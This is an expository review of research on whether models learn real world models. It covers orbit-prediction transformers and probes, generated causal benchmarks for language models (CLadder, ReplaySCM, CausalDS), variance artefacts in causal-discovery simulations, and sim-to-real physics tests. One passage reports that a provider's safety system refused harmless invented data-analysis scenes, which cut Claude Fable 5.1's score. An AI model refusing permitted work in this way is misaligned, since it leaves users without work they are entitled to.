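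Pretraining did help the transformer with other questions about the board. It correctly identified which player had more tiles after each move 95.6% of the time with pretraining and 75.4% without. It must therefore have learned something useful about the board during pretraining that the probe's datasets of 100 examples did not reveal.

Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores also do better on three such questions. They combine the two scores into a ratio, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), and give its correlations with accuracy as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without signs. Recalculating the correlations from their tables gives the same magnitudes, but all three are negative, so a higher ratio went with lower accuracy. A simple recurrent network trained from scratch had by far the highest ratio and was the worst or nearly the worst on each question. These results are therefore not evidence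 that a good probe score predicts success on new tasks.

### The reply: smoothness, noise and a short memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked in *From Kepler to Newton* why the orbit transformer failed and whether a different design could fix it. They first examined how it represented positions. A network that uses tokens starts with an unrelated list of numbers for each bin, so neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than bins at opposite ends of the range. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

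The original transformer had only partly learned the bins' positions. The best linear readout of a bin's position from its list of numbers had an R² of 0.86. When Liu and colleagues plotted the network's representations of bins along a circular orbit, they formed four fuzzy clouds instead of a circle. They argue that a network can't calculate a force that depends on distance if it represents distances this badly.

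To see what a good map requires, they trained small transformers on sine waves and varied the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D. The error of the map approximately followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

Rounding positions to bins also hides the force itself. Over a short time step, Newton's laws give

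next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

For the Earth, the last term, which is the effect of gravity, is about 0.0145 AU over a week, while a bin is 0.0143 AU wide. Rounding the three positions can change the result by up to two bins in each coordinate, which is more than the effect itself. For Jupiter, the effect is only about a twenty-seventh of a bin. The effect is larger over six-month intervals, but the Earth completes half an orbit in that time, so the formula no longer holds. A network can average out rounding errors by fitting a curve to many positions, so these data suit Kepler's method better than Newton's.

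Liu and colleagues made three changes and tested them on a simpler set of orbits, in which a single planet moves around a fixed star and gravity has the same strength every time.

The first was to use coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens. Vafa and colleagues had tried this too and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues found that the likely reason is that small errors grow when a network uses its own predictions as input, and the predicted planet often falls into the star or flies away. Tokens limit this by rounding each prediction to a permitted value.

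The second change added random noise to the positions the network received in training, but not to those it had to predict, so the network learned to correct small errors in its input. With moderate noise, networks that used ordinary numbers predicted orbits better than the best networks that used tokens, at every training set size tested. Without noise, they could do worse than networks that used tokens when there was plenty of data, as in the original study.

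These two changes did not produce a Newtonian network. With 100 past positions as input, the network seemed to use a Keplerian method. A linear readout of its internal activity recovered the size and shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. The third change limited the input to the last two positions. The R² then rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse. Input lengths between 2 and 100 gave intermediate results.

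The network with the long input predicted more accurately, so anyone choosing between the two by prediction error would have picked the one that fits ellipses.

### Is the short-memory network Newtonian?

The readouts are weaker evidence than an R² of 0.999 suggests. Acceleration is roughly a weighted sum of three successive positions, which follows from the formula for the next position. If a network stores the last two positions and its own prediction in a simple form, a linear readout can estimate the force from them, regardless of how the network made the prediction. This may be why the readout reached an R² of 0.9 even in the network that fits ellipses.

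The design is a stronger argument, because a network that receives only two positions can't fit a curve to a long history. It has to work out the next position from the planet's current position and motion, as one would with Newton's laws. But two positions are enough only because gravity is the same in every orbit. In the original data, the heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest, so a network would need at least three positions to work out how strongly a star pulls. Liu and colleagues did not test their design on such data.

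A more direct test would be to intervene in the simulator by giving a planet a sudden push halfway through its orbit and leaving gravity unchanged. The planet would then move onto a new ellipse that depends only on its position and velocity after the push. A network that calculates forces from two positions should follow the new path once both positions come from after the push. A network that fits one ellipse to 100 positions should make errors for much longer, because its input would include points from both ellipses.

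Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would cope better with unfamiliar situations. They did not repeat the inductive bias probe, so it is unknown whether their network would group inputs by state when fine-tuned on new tasks.

*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) kept the 7,000 bins and trained transformers of about the same size as the original to predict the next position and also report physical quantities. Learning to report angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, improved the predicted orbits. So a network that uses tokens can still benefit from physical information. But models that reported a physical quantity more accurately did not always make better long-range predictions, which is another reason for caution about readouts.

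### Which conclusions survive

The reply strengthens the conclusion that accurate prediction does not prove a model has learned Newtonian mechanics, because the Keplerian model in the reply predicted better.

The claim that the original transformer learned nothing like Newton's law is less secure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained transformer unchanged and fitted a linear readout to its internal activity. On 50 sets of orbits outside the training distribution, the forces predicted by the readout had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. The same readout applied to the raw input reached 0.45, and the fully fine-tuned transformer reached only 0.05. The parts of the network that changed most during fine-tuning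 lost some of their information about speed and distance.

Internò and colleagues blame the narrow data used for fine-tuning, in which every star had the same mass. This could explain the poor force predictions for our solar system, where all eight planets orbit the Sun, but not the failure in the larger force test, where the stars had many different masses. Their readout also did not recover the full law. Symbolic regression on its output found a 1/r² term plus a remainder that depended on distance and the star's mass.

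Still, the readout casts doubt on a stronger claim in the ICML 2026 abstract of *From Kepler to Newton*, that the correct model is "impossible to learn" without built-in assumptions such as smoothness. The transformer studied by Internò and colleagues had none of the three changes, yet its activity contained a fair approximation of the force.

The original probe result still holds as a description of behaviour. After fine-tuning on a few labels, this transformer did not generalise according to the Newtonian state, which matters to anyone who plans to fine-tune such a network in the same way. To find out how much of the failure comes from fine-tuning, one could run the same 100 tasks with the transformer's weights frozen, training only a linear readout for each task. Running the tasks on the networks with two and with 100 positions too would show whether the design that makes forces easier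 to read out also makes a network use them.

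## Language models tested on generated causal worlds

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about causes, so a model asked whether smoking causes lung cancer can answer correctly by repeating a statement from that text. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model could infer a cause from data or predict the result of an unfamiliar intervention.

A language model can score well on a causal test by recalling answers instead of inferring causes. If it remembers the answers to 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, it will get about 90% right. In *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues argue that models can probably solve many causal tests by retrieving knowledge of the subject.

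To prevent this, a tester can sample a new structural causal model and calculate the answers from its equations. Nobody has written about this causal model, so the language model being tested can't have memorized the answers.

Jin and colleagues released CLadder, an early test of this kind, in 2023. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) explains that CLadder fills text templates from a fixed set of causal graphs and gives every probability needed for the answer. The questions cover associations, interventions and counterfactuals (what would have happened in the same case under a different choice).

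A question in this style might give the mix of materials and colours among the factory's blocks, state that only steel ones slide, and ask how often a block would slide if someone painted it red. A model that confuses painting a block red with seeing a red block would answer 5% instead of 50%. But a model could also reach 50% by ignoring the colours because it has read that paint rarely makes things slide.

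*Caliper* (2026) tests how much familiar variable names help language models, which get 50% to 70% of the answers right on tests such as CLadder. The researchers replaced the names with placeholders and left the causal graph and the probabilities the same. Accuracy fell in 39 of 40 comparisons, each of one model on one test. Names therefore matter, but recall may not be the only reason, since placeholders are also harder to keep apart in a long question. A test with familiar names that suggest the wrong answer would help separate the two explanations. If models rely on recall, these names should lower accuracy more than placeholders do.

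CLadder also leaves little to infer, because it supplies the probabilities and every question has an answer. Three studies from 2026 provide less of this help, but their harder tasks also create more ways for a model to fail that are unrelated to causes, such as misreading the story, writing faulty code or miscalculating.

### A causal world learned from text

*Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* puts the new causal model in the training data instead of the question. The researchers generate a causal graph with Boolean rules, so every variable is either true or false. They turn cases from this world into text, fine-tune language models on it, and ask the models questions about the world. Language models ordinarily acquire knowledge in a similar way, but here the researchers can control which examples a model receives.

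There are three types of task: simple prediction, association and intervention. Suppose an alarm sounds if there is smoke and the power is on, and a door unlocks if and only if the alarm sounds. The three types of question might then be:

- Prediction: there is smoke and the power is on. Does the alarm sound?
- Association: the door is unlocked. Is there smoke?
- Intervention: someone unlocks the door by hand. Does that show there is smoke?

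The answers are yes, yes and no. The last two differ because setting the door by hand cuts its link to the alarm.

The models learned individual rules, such as the one for the alarm. They could also handle a changed mix of cases if their training had included some examples from it, much as a few exceptions helped the image classifiers and the game-playing agents. But they had trouble joining rules into chains they had not seen in training. In the example, a model might have learned both rules and still fail to predict that smoke unlocks the door. The models also did poorly on new scenario structures, and what they learned for one task did not transfer well to related tasks. The researchers conclude that the models store local causal information without forming an accurate model of the whole world.

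This design controls for several other explanations. The world is new, so a model can't recall it from earlier training. Boolean rules require no arithmetic, and the models' success with individual rules suggests that they could read the text. However, a model has to retrieve two rules from training before it can combine them, so a wrong answer about a chain could come from either step. Putting both rules in the question would test only whether the model can combine them.

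*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) trained a language model to answer questions about causal models given in the prompt as computer code, with meaningless variable names. The training also improved its answers about causal models described in ordinary language with unfamiliar medical terms. Transfer may therefore be easier when a model is given the causal rules than when it has to learn them from examples, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove this.

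### Rules that must survive a new intervention

*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) asks language models to infer the rules from data and write them in a form a program can run. Each problem has 6 to 10 variables with values of 0 or 1. Three are roots, which have no causes among the other variables. Every other variable follows a rule built from "not", "and", "or", "xor" (exactly one is true) and "iff" (both are the same). Names such as X1 and X2 are assigned at random, so they contain no clues. The language model receives 8 to 11 tables, each showing about a dozen cases under one intervention or none.

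A scoring program then runs the submitted rules on the tables the language model received and on eight others with new interventions. It sets the variables fixed by the intervention, copies the values of the roots and calculates the rest. Formulas that give the same results get the same credit, even if they are written differently.

A case with three variables shows why the new interventions matter. Suppose X1 is a root, X2 is always "not X1", and the rule for X3 is unknown. Without an intervention, X3 equals X1 in every row and is also the opposite of X2, so both "X3 := X1" and "X3 := not X2" fit. Setting X2 to 1 separates them:

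| Intervention | X1 | X2 | Recorded X3 | "not X2" gives | "X1" gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 set to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X2 set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row rules out "X3 := X1", but "X3 := X1 and not X2" still fits all four rows. It differs from "not X2" only when X1 and X2 are both 0, which never happens in this table. Batzoglou measures the percentage of possible causes' value combinations that appear in a problem's tables. The average was 89% in the 100 problems he examined most closely.

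The problems vary in how much of the causal structure the language model is given. In some, it receives an order in which causes always come before their effects. In others, the order is hidden, so the model must also consider rules such as "X2 := not X3". Seven non-root variables can be arranged in 5,040 orders.

The table shows how often four language models and a search program found rules that fit all the given tables, and how often those rules also fit all eight new tables.

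| System | Order given: fits given tables | Order given: also passes new ones | Order hidden: fits given tables | Order hidden: also passes new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 34% | 63% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 29% | 42% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 26% | 18% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36% | 15% | 30% | 10% |
| Search program | 98% | 60% | 90% | 54% |

Newer models have since replaced several of these models. The search program almost always found rules that fit the given tables, but those rules failed on a new intervention in about 40% of cases, which shows that more than one set of rules often fits the same tables. A language model can also lose points by choosing the wrong one of two rules that fit equally well.

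To reduce this ambiguity, Batzoglou added tables until none of the alternative rules found by the language models or the search programs still fitted. After that, any language model's rules that fitted the given tables also fitted all the new ones. The remaining difficulty was finding rules that fitted at all, which was still harder when the order was hidden.

Hiding which variables are roots caused a much larger drop. GPT-5.4 then fitted the given tables in 8% of problems and passed the new tables in 2%, compared with 95% and 56% for the search program.

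### Wrong rules, wrong format or too much searching

The scores are low partly because an answer with even one wrong rule is marked wrong. With the order hidden, GPT-5.4 identified the correct set of causes for 74% of individual variables, but did so for every variable in only 28% of problems. If errors were independent, a 74% success rate per variable would produce fully correct answers to about 22% of problems with five such variables. GPT-5.4 therefore inferred much of the structure even in many of the problems it failed.

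Format errors explain little, because the scoring program could extract usable rules from 97% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers when the order was hidden, even though only 76% followed the requested format exactly. The program ignored surrounding text and never corrected a formula. Batzoglou regenerated some unusable answers, so these figures don't show how often a first attempt would work.

Another version of the task tests whether models can read the tables and write valid rules. The model receives rules that fit the tables and has to find a different set that also fits, and an intervention that would distinguish the two sets. On 100 problems with the order hidden, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 95%, although it had found fitting rules by itself in only 11% of the same problems. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 84% and 62%. So Gemini's main difficulty was not reading the tables or writing in the required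 format.

Even with this control, the models could still have failed because they did not search through enough possibilities, even if they could work out what an intervention does. The successful answers usually kept most of the supplied rules and changed only a small part, which takes far less checking than building a complete set. The language models also could not run code, while the search program could try thousands of formulas. Giving the same models a tool for running code would show how much of the gap comes from searching.

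### A story, a data set and a hidden causal model

Leban and colleagues do let their models run code. They test language models as data-analysis agents, which receive a story and data files and can write and run programs to answer a question. The researchers create each scene in four steps:

1. They sample a causal graph, sometimes with a hidden variable.
2. A language model gives the variables names from a real field and writes a story. Further checks compare the names and the story with the graph, and the model revises them if necessary.
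3. Equations with random noise generate the data, and the correct answers come from the same equations.
4. In many scenes, noisy measurements replace some variables. The agent gets the true values for only a small part of the data, from 4% to 15% of the training rows.

The models could still rely on recall in principle, because the researchers start most stories from a known pair of causes and effects. So they gave the same scenes different stories and variable names, and the two models tested this way gave stable results. This is compatible with *Caliper*, which removed meaningful names instead of replacing them with others.

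The questions fall into ten families at three levels:

| Level | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Association | Predict an outcome, measure an association, or check whether selecting cases by a common effect creates a misleading one |
| Intervention | Draw the story's causal graph, decide whether the data can determine an effect, estimate the effect, or find faults in a method of adjustment |
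| Counterfactual | Decide whether the data can answer a counterfactual question, estimate the effect on those who received a treatment, or separate direct from indirect effects |

Twelve agents each took two exams, and repeated each exam three times in total. One exam has 100 tasks, with a mix based largely on published causal studies and other collections. The other has 200 harder tasks, most with very noisy measurements. The pass rate below covers questions with a single correct answer, including those where the answer is "the data can't determine this". The overall score, where lower is better, also includes errors in estimates, margins of uncertainty and lists of variables or arrows.

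| Agent | Pass rate, realistic exam | Overall score, realistic exam | Pass rate, hard exam | Overall score, hard exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 0.21 | 90% | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 73% | 0.27 | 73% | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% | 0.28 | 65% | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74% | 0.28 | 84% | 0.64 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 0.29 | 85% | 0.63 |
| Kimi K3 | 67% | 0.29 | 64% | 0.97 |
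| K2-MoVA 36B | 72% | 0.30 | 72% | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 0.35 | 65% | 1.14 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 77% | 0.38 | 79% | 0.95 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 67% | 0.39 | 58% | 1.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 0.56 | 69% | 1.42 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59% | 0.66 | 47% | 1.59 |

GPT-6 Astra clearly has the highest pass rate on the realistic exam, but the order of the models in the middle of the table is uncertain. Each pass rate comes from only about 34 questions, so a rate near 75% has a standard error of about 7 points. Astra was also more consistent than GLM 5.3. On a fixed set of 34 questions, Astra passed 94% in all three attempts, while GLM 5.3 passed 82% at least once but only 65% every time.

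On the realistic exam, the agents did better on counterfactual questions than on association questions, with combined scores of 0.14 and 0.49 (lower is better). Most of the counterfactual tasks only required judging whether the data could determine an answer, whereas the association tasks included numerical predictions with large errors.

### When the data can't determine the effect

The most common reasoning error was to claim that the data could determine an effect when the causal graph did not support this. This can happen in a scene where a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate their fields, and irrigation increases soil erosion. The permeability of the subsoil affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it.

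The subsidy is an instrument, meaning that it changes whether farmers irrigate but affects erosion only through irrigation. In the story, fields with impermeable subsoil are never irrigated, whatever the subsidy. Suppose these are half of all fields, and irrigation increases erosion by 2 tonnes per hectare on the others. On the impermeable fields, its effect could be 0 or 6 tonnes per hectare, and the data would look the same because those fields are never irrigated. The average effect over all fields would be 1 tonne per hectare in the first case and 4 in the second. The correct answer is therefore that the data can't determine the average effect.

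An analyst could still get a single figure, an average of 2 tonnes, by assuming that irrigation has the same effect on every field. Researchers often make assumptions of this kind when they use instruments, but answers on the exam must follow from the causal graph alone. Leban and colleagues report that unsupported claims usually involved an instrument. Some agents may have followed a common statistical practice without checking its assumptions, which is a different mistake from getting the direction of cause and effect wrong. One could test this by adding a sentence to the story saying that the effect is the same everywhere, or that it varies, and seeing whether the answers change.

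Even agents that correctly answered nearly every question they had enough data to answer recognised only about half of the questions they should have refused for lack of data.

### Good estimates with too little uncertainty

Many tasks require a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Every agent's intervals contained it less often than that. In about three quarters of the misses, the estimate at the center of the interval was good but the interval was too narrow. An agent can make this statistical error even after getting the causal question right.

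The scoring rule penalises it heavily. Before rescaling, the score for a 95% interval is

interval score = width + 40 × distance by which the interval misses the true value

If the true effect is 2.0, an interval from 1.7 to 1.9 scores 0.2 + 40 × 0.1 = 4.2. An interval from 1.5 to 2.1 has the same midpoint but scores only 0.6 because it contains the true value. Poor intervals are the main reason GPT-6 Astra came fourth on the hard exam despite having the highest pass rate.

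The noisy measurements help separate statistical errors from causal ones, because noise makes an effect harder to estimate but doesn't change whether the data could in principle determine it. On the hard exam, numerical errors varied much more with the amount of noise than pass rates did, so noise mainly affected the estimates.

The researchers chose the rows with true values to cover each variable's range evenly, which reduces the correlations between variables to about a quarter or a third of their usual strength. An agent can use these rows to learn how a measurement relates to the true value. But if the outcome is among the noisy variables, an agent that estimates the causal effect from these rows alone will tend to underestimate it.

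### Reading, coding and refusals

Some tasks ask the agent only to draw the causal graph described in the story. On the realistic exam, 606 of the 612 answers to these tasks were perfect, across all agents and attempts. Three of the other six were refusals, and three were errors by agents that got the same scenes right in their other attempts. Misreading the story therefore can't explain the large differences in pass rates.

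These stories may be easier to read than ordinary reports, because the checks required every arrow in the graph to appear in the text. In other experiments with causal narratives, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues found that leading language models often relied on superficial heuristics.

Errors in running code were the least common type and rarely recurred when an agent repeated a task. Leban and colleagues separate them from mistakes about whether the data can determine an effect and from poor statistical estimates.

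Refusals lowered the score of Claude Fable 5.1 in particular. Its provider's safety system blocked some of the harmless invented scenes, so it gave usable answers to only 35 of the 39 numerical tasks on the realistic exam. On questions with a single correct answer, a refusal counted as a failure. Before drawing the tasks for the hard exam, the researchers removed scenes that had triggered a refusal in a trial run. The model's pass rate was 85% on the hard exam and 69% on the realistic one. The exams contain different tasks, so refusals may not explain the whole difference, but the 69% can't be read as a measure of causal reasoning alone.

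## Simulator artefacts and agreement with real data

A simulated test can mislead even when all its labels are correct. A model that does well on simulated inputs may do badly on real ones, and the simulator may leave a pattern in the data that reveals the answer. Researchers have studied such patterns most closely in causal discovery, where an algorithm has to work out from a table of data which variables affect which. Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing Structural Causal Models*, explain that real data sets with an agreed causal graph are rare. Most comparisons of these algorithms therefore use data from randomly drawn structural causal models.

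### Sorting by variance

Consider a chain of three variables:

- X := noise
- Y := X + noise
- Z := Y + noise

The noise terms are independent, so their variances add. Each has a variance of 1, so the variances of X, Y and Z are 1, 2 and 3. Sorting the variables from lowest to highest variance therefore gives the causal order. Regressing each variable on those before it completes the graph. For example, the regression for Z gives Y a weight of 1 and X a weight of 0, so Z gets an arrow from Y only.

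This procedure needs no causal reasoning, and it fails when the units change. If X is a length recorded in centimetres instead of metres, its variance is 10,000 times larger and the procedure puts it last, although the causes have not changed.

*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) showed that commonly used simulations have this pattern. The paper defines varsortability as the share of directed paths in the graph that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. The chain has three such paths (X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z) and a varsortability of 1. With X in centimetres, its varsortability falls to 1/3. A value near 0.5 means that variance gives little information about the causal order.

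Variance usually grows along the causal order because of how researchers choose the weights. A typical simulation draws the weight of each arrow at random between 0.5 and 2, with either sign. Two thirds of these weights are larger than 1 in size, which is normally enough to make an effect vary more than its cause. The effect also gets variance from its own noise and from any other causes. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in simulations of this kind, but was 0.57 on real measurements of signalling proteins.

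### The effect on published comparisons

NOTEARS and GOLEM, two algorithms that search for a graph by continuous optimisation, had recovered simulated graphs with surprising accuracy. Reisach and colleagues compared them with a baseline that only sorts the variables by variance and then runs regressions. They followed the set-up of the original studies, with 10 to 50 variables and 1,000 samples, and the baseline did as well as both algorithms. When they rescaled every variable to a variance of 1, NOTEARS and one version of GOLEM did far worse. A second version of GOLEM improved but still did not recover the correct graph.

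NOTEARS depends on units because it minimises the total squared error of predicting each variable from its supposed causes. A variable with no causes contributes its whole variance to the total. For X and Y alone, the two possible directions give these errors:

| Data | Error if X causes Y | Error if Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| As generated | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 |
| X in centimetres | 10,000 + 1 = 10,001 | 2 + 5,000 = 5,002 |
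| Both rescaled to variance 1 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

The correct direction has the smaller error in the first row and the larger one in the second. After rescaling, the two directions tie.

Variances help to identify the graph in some cases, such as when all the noise terms are known to have the same variance. But measuring every variable in the same unit is not enough to justify using variance. Reisach and colleagues give the example of a darts player whose distance from the board affects how far the darts land from the target. Both distances are in centimetres, but the second may well vary less than the first.

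Scale also affected results in the Causality 4 Climate competition. The size of the regression coefficients indicated which causal links existed, and ordinary regression on the raw data beat algorithms designed for causal discovery.

### What rescaling leaves behind

Rescaling makes the variances equal but leaves the correlations unchanged. In the chain, the correlation between X and Y is 1/√2, or 0.71, and the correlation between Y and Z is 2/√6, or 0.82. Variance accumulates along the chain, so new noise makes up a smaller share of each successive variable. If the chain continued in the same way, the correlation across the tenth arrow would be 0.95. Reisach and colleagues found that the direction of a rescaled chain can often be inferred by assuming that correlations between neighbouring variables rise along the causal direction.

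If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), one normally can't use data without interventions to distinguish this chain from the reverse, in which Z affects Y and Y affects X. With noise variances of 1, however, the reversed chain gives the same correlations only if the arrow from Y to X has a weight of 0.58. Someone who knows that the simulator never uses weights below 1 can therefore rule out the reversed chain. Ormaniec and colleagues prove a more general result for graphs that have no loops even when one ignores the direction of the arrows. If all weights are larger than 1 in size and all noise terms have the same variance, rescaled data leave the direction of at most one arrow undetermined in each connected group of arrows that would otherwise be ambiguous.

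*A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (2023) uses a related clue that also survives rescaling. It sorts variables by how well all the others predict each one, measured by R². For the chain this gives the order X, Z, Y, which is only partly right, but in larger simulated graphs the method can compete with established algorithms. The corresponding measure of sortability, for which 0.5 is neutral, was 0.82 on the protein data, so real data may contain this clue too. The paper recommends reporting the sorting method's performance on every benchmark. *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery* (2024) compared three ways of simulating data and found that the strength of the clue depended on both the simulation method and the type of graph.

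Ormaniec and colleagues propose rescaling each variable before the simulator uses it to calculate its effects. This makes both correlations in the chain 0.71. Sorting by R² did worse on such data, as intended. AVICI, a neural network trained on simulated data sets to predict their graphs, also did worse, which suggests that it had learned to use the simulator's correlations as a shortcut.

NOTEARS did better on these data than on data rescaled afterwards, although neither kind contains the variance clue. Rescaling afterwards leaves some variables almost completely determined by their causes, so the noise levels differ widely between variables. NOTEARS works best when noise levels are equal, so its poor results on data rescaled afterwards may be partly due to the unequal noise rather than to the loss of the variance clue.

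### Sampling many kinds of causal model

Even after one artefact is fixed, a benchmark still depends on the kind of causal model its designers chose. *CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that varies this choice. The paper's experiments test methods that estimate the effects of interventions. The tester defines a "space of interest", which specifies the kinds of causal model, question and data to include. One space might have linear equations, 15 to 20 variables and 1,000 samples. The program draws a random graph, equations and noise from this space and generates the data. It then simulates the intervention in each question to estimate the correct answer.

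The researchers compared four methods on 500 random causal models per space, with five questions about each model. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated effects. The percentages show how often VACA returned no usable answer, which never happened with the other methods.

| Equations and data | CausalNF | DCM | NCM | VACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1,000 samples | 0.463 | 0.153 | 0.462 | 0.421 (53% failed) |
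| Small neural networks, 1,000 samples | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.011 | 0.009 (5% failed) |
| Same, with more variables | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.010 | 0.009 (12% failed) |
| Same, with more variables and 50 samples | 0.036 | 0.078 | 0.010 | 0.010 (0% failed) |

A study limited to linear equations would have ranked DCM first, but it came last in the other three spaces. Cutting the data from 1,000 samples to 50 nearly tripled DCM's error and hardly changed NCM's. Even on linear equations, DCM's average doesn't show that it made a few very large errors, the largest of which was 34. VACA's average for linear equations is hard to compare with the others because the method failed on more than half of the causal models.

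All four methods had much smaller errors when the equations were neural networks. Panayiotou and colleagues suggest that small random networks produce smooth functions that are easy to estimate, especially for methods based on neural networks. If so, the methods benefit from resembling the simulator. Part of the difference may also come from the scale of the outcome, since squared errors grow with its variance and variance builds up along linear chains. Dividing each squared error by the outcome's variance would remove this effect.

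The researchers also compared their random causal models with eleven used in the CausalNF study. On a two-dimensional map of the models' measured characteristics, the eleven formed a small cluster, while the random models spread widely. Reducing many measurements to two dimensions distorts distances, so the map doesn't show how much more varied the random models are.

Random sampling has its own biases. Panayiotou and colleagues prove that, with sufficiently flexible discrete equations, their program can produce any data set in the chosen space. But some kinds of model, such as linear ones, are very unlikely to appear unless the tester asks for them, so an average score depends on how often the program draws each kind. The program also does not yet support rescaled causal models, so anyone who uses it to test causal discovery should include the sorting baselines.

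### Simulated and real physics questions

Even a test without giveaway patterns may not predict how a model behaves on real inputs. Hofmeijer and colleagues discuss this gap between simulated and real data mainly for object detectors that are trained on synthetic images and then used on real ones. Simulated tests of finished models often reverse this order, because the model learned from real images or text and the simulated inputs are unfamiliar.

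Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, measured agreement for written physics questions. Their system, Sim2Reason, assembles random scenes from parts such as pulleys, blocks and springs, runs them in the physics engine MuJoCo, and turns the results into questions, such as how fast a block is moving after three seconds. The researchers use the questions mainly to train language models but also propose them as a test.

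Some of these questions had shortcuts. If a block rests on a movable wedge, for example, a language model might treat the two as one object and still get the right number. To find such questions, the researchers removed one part of the scene or glued parts together and reran the simulation. They discarded the questions whose answers stayed the same, about 15% of the total. A small model trained on the remaining questions got 13.2% of olympiad mechanics problems right, compared with 7.1% after training without this filter and 5.7% before training. The olympiad set has only 77 problems, so the filter's advantage is about five problems.

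Across the models they tested, accuracy on simulated questions and accuracy on the olympiad problems had a rank correlation of 0.79. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models. It is 1 if both tests put them in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Five of the results show how much the scores themselves differed:

| Language model | Simulated questions | Olympiad problems |
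|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 14.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.9% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained on simulated questions | 21.9% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on simulated questions | 12.5% | 13.2% |

Prabhudesai and colleagues list simulated and olympiad scores for five models before and after training on simulated questions. The training often raised simulated scores by more than olympiad scores, which makes it misleading to compare trained models with untrained ones on simulated questions. For example, the trained Qwen2.5-32B beat the untrained Qwen3-30B by 7 points on simulated questions but scored 10 points lower on olympiad problems. The rank correlation between simulated and olympiad scores is 0.75 over all ten results, but 0.9 among the five untrained models and among the five trained ones.

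Another training method, imitating solutions written by stronger models, raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on simulated questions from 14% to 16% but lowered its olympiad score from 19.8% to 15.9%.

The models in the table range from 3 to 32 billion parameters, and larger models tend to do better on most exams. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect general ability rather than ability in physics. One could check this by measuring how well a mathematics test without physics predicts the olympiad ranking. If it predicted the ranking as well as the simulated questions do, those questions would add little to the prediction.

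### The same scenes filmed and simulated

In *PhysicsMind*, Mak, Zhu and colleagues (2026) filmed simple tabletop experiments and simulated similar ones in two dimensions. They gave nine vision-language models multiple-choice questions on both the filmed and simulated versions of scenes about an object's centre of mass.

| Vision-language model | Real scenes | Simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 35.0% |
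| DeepSeek-VL2 | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| o4-mini | 52.5% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 32.5% |
| Grok-4 | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| GLM-4.5V | 35.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.5% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.0% | 37.5% |

GPT-5 ranked fifth on simulated scenes but first on real ones, and Qwen3-VL-8B rose from near the bottom to second. The rank correlation between the simulated and real scores is close to zero, so the simulated scores would not have helped in choosing a model for the real scenes.

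The ranking is imprecise, however. Every score is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests 40 questions per column, and a score near 50% on 40 questions has a standard error of about 8 points. GPT-5's fall of 35 points is still too large to be chance. The result for DeepSeek-R1 is doubtful, because another table in the paper gives it 48% on what appears to be the same real test. Without DeepSeek-R1, the rank correlation is still only about 0.2.

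Mak and colleagues suggest that the commercial models did better on real scenes because their training images look more like photographs than like simple drawings. Rendering the same simulated scenes photorealistically could test this. If GPT-5's score rose towards 70%, the drawing style, rather than the physics, would be the likely cause of its errors.

Video generators showed the opposite pattern. For six of the seven that Mak and colleagues tested, the generated objects overlapped more with the correct ones in simulated scenes than in real ones. Veo 3.1, for example, scored 0.15 on simulated scenes and 0.02 on real ones, where 1 is perfect overlap. Because the gap can go in either direction, no fixed correction would convert scores on simulated scenes into scores on real ones.

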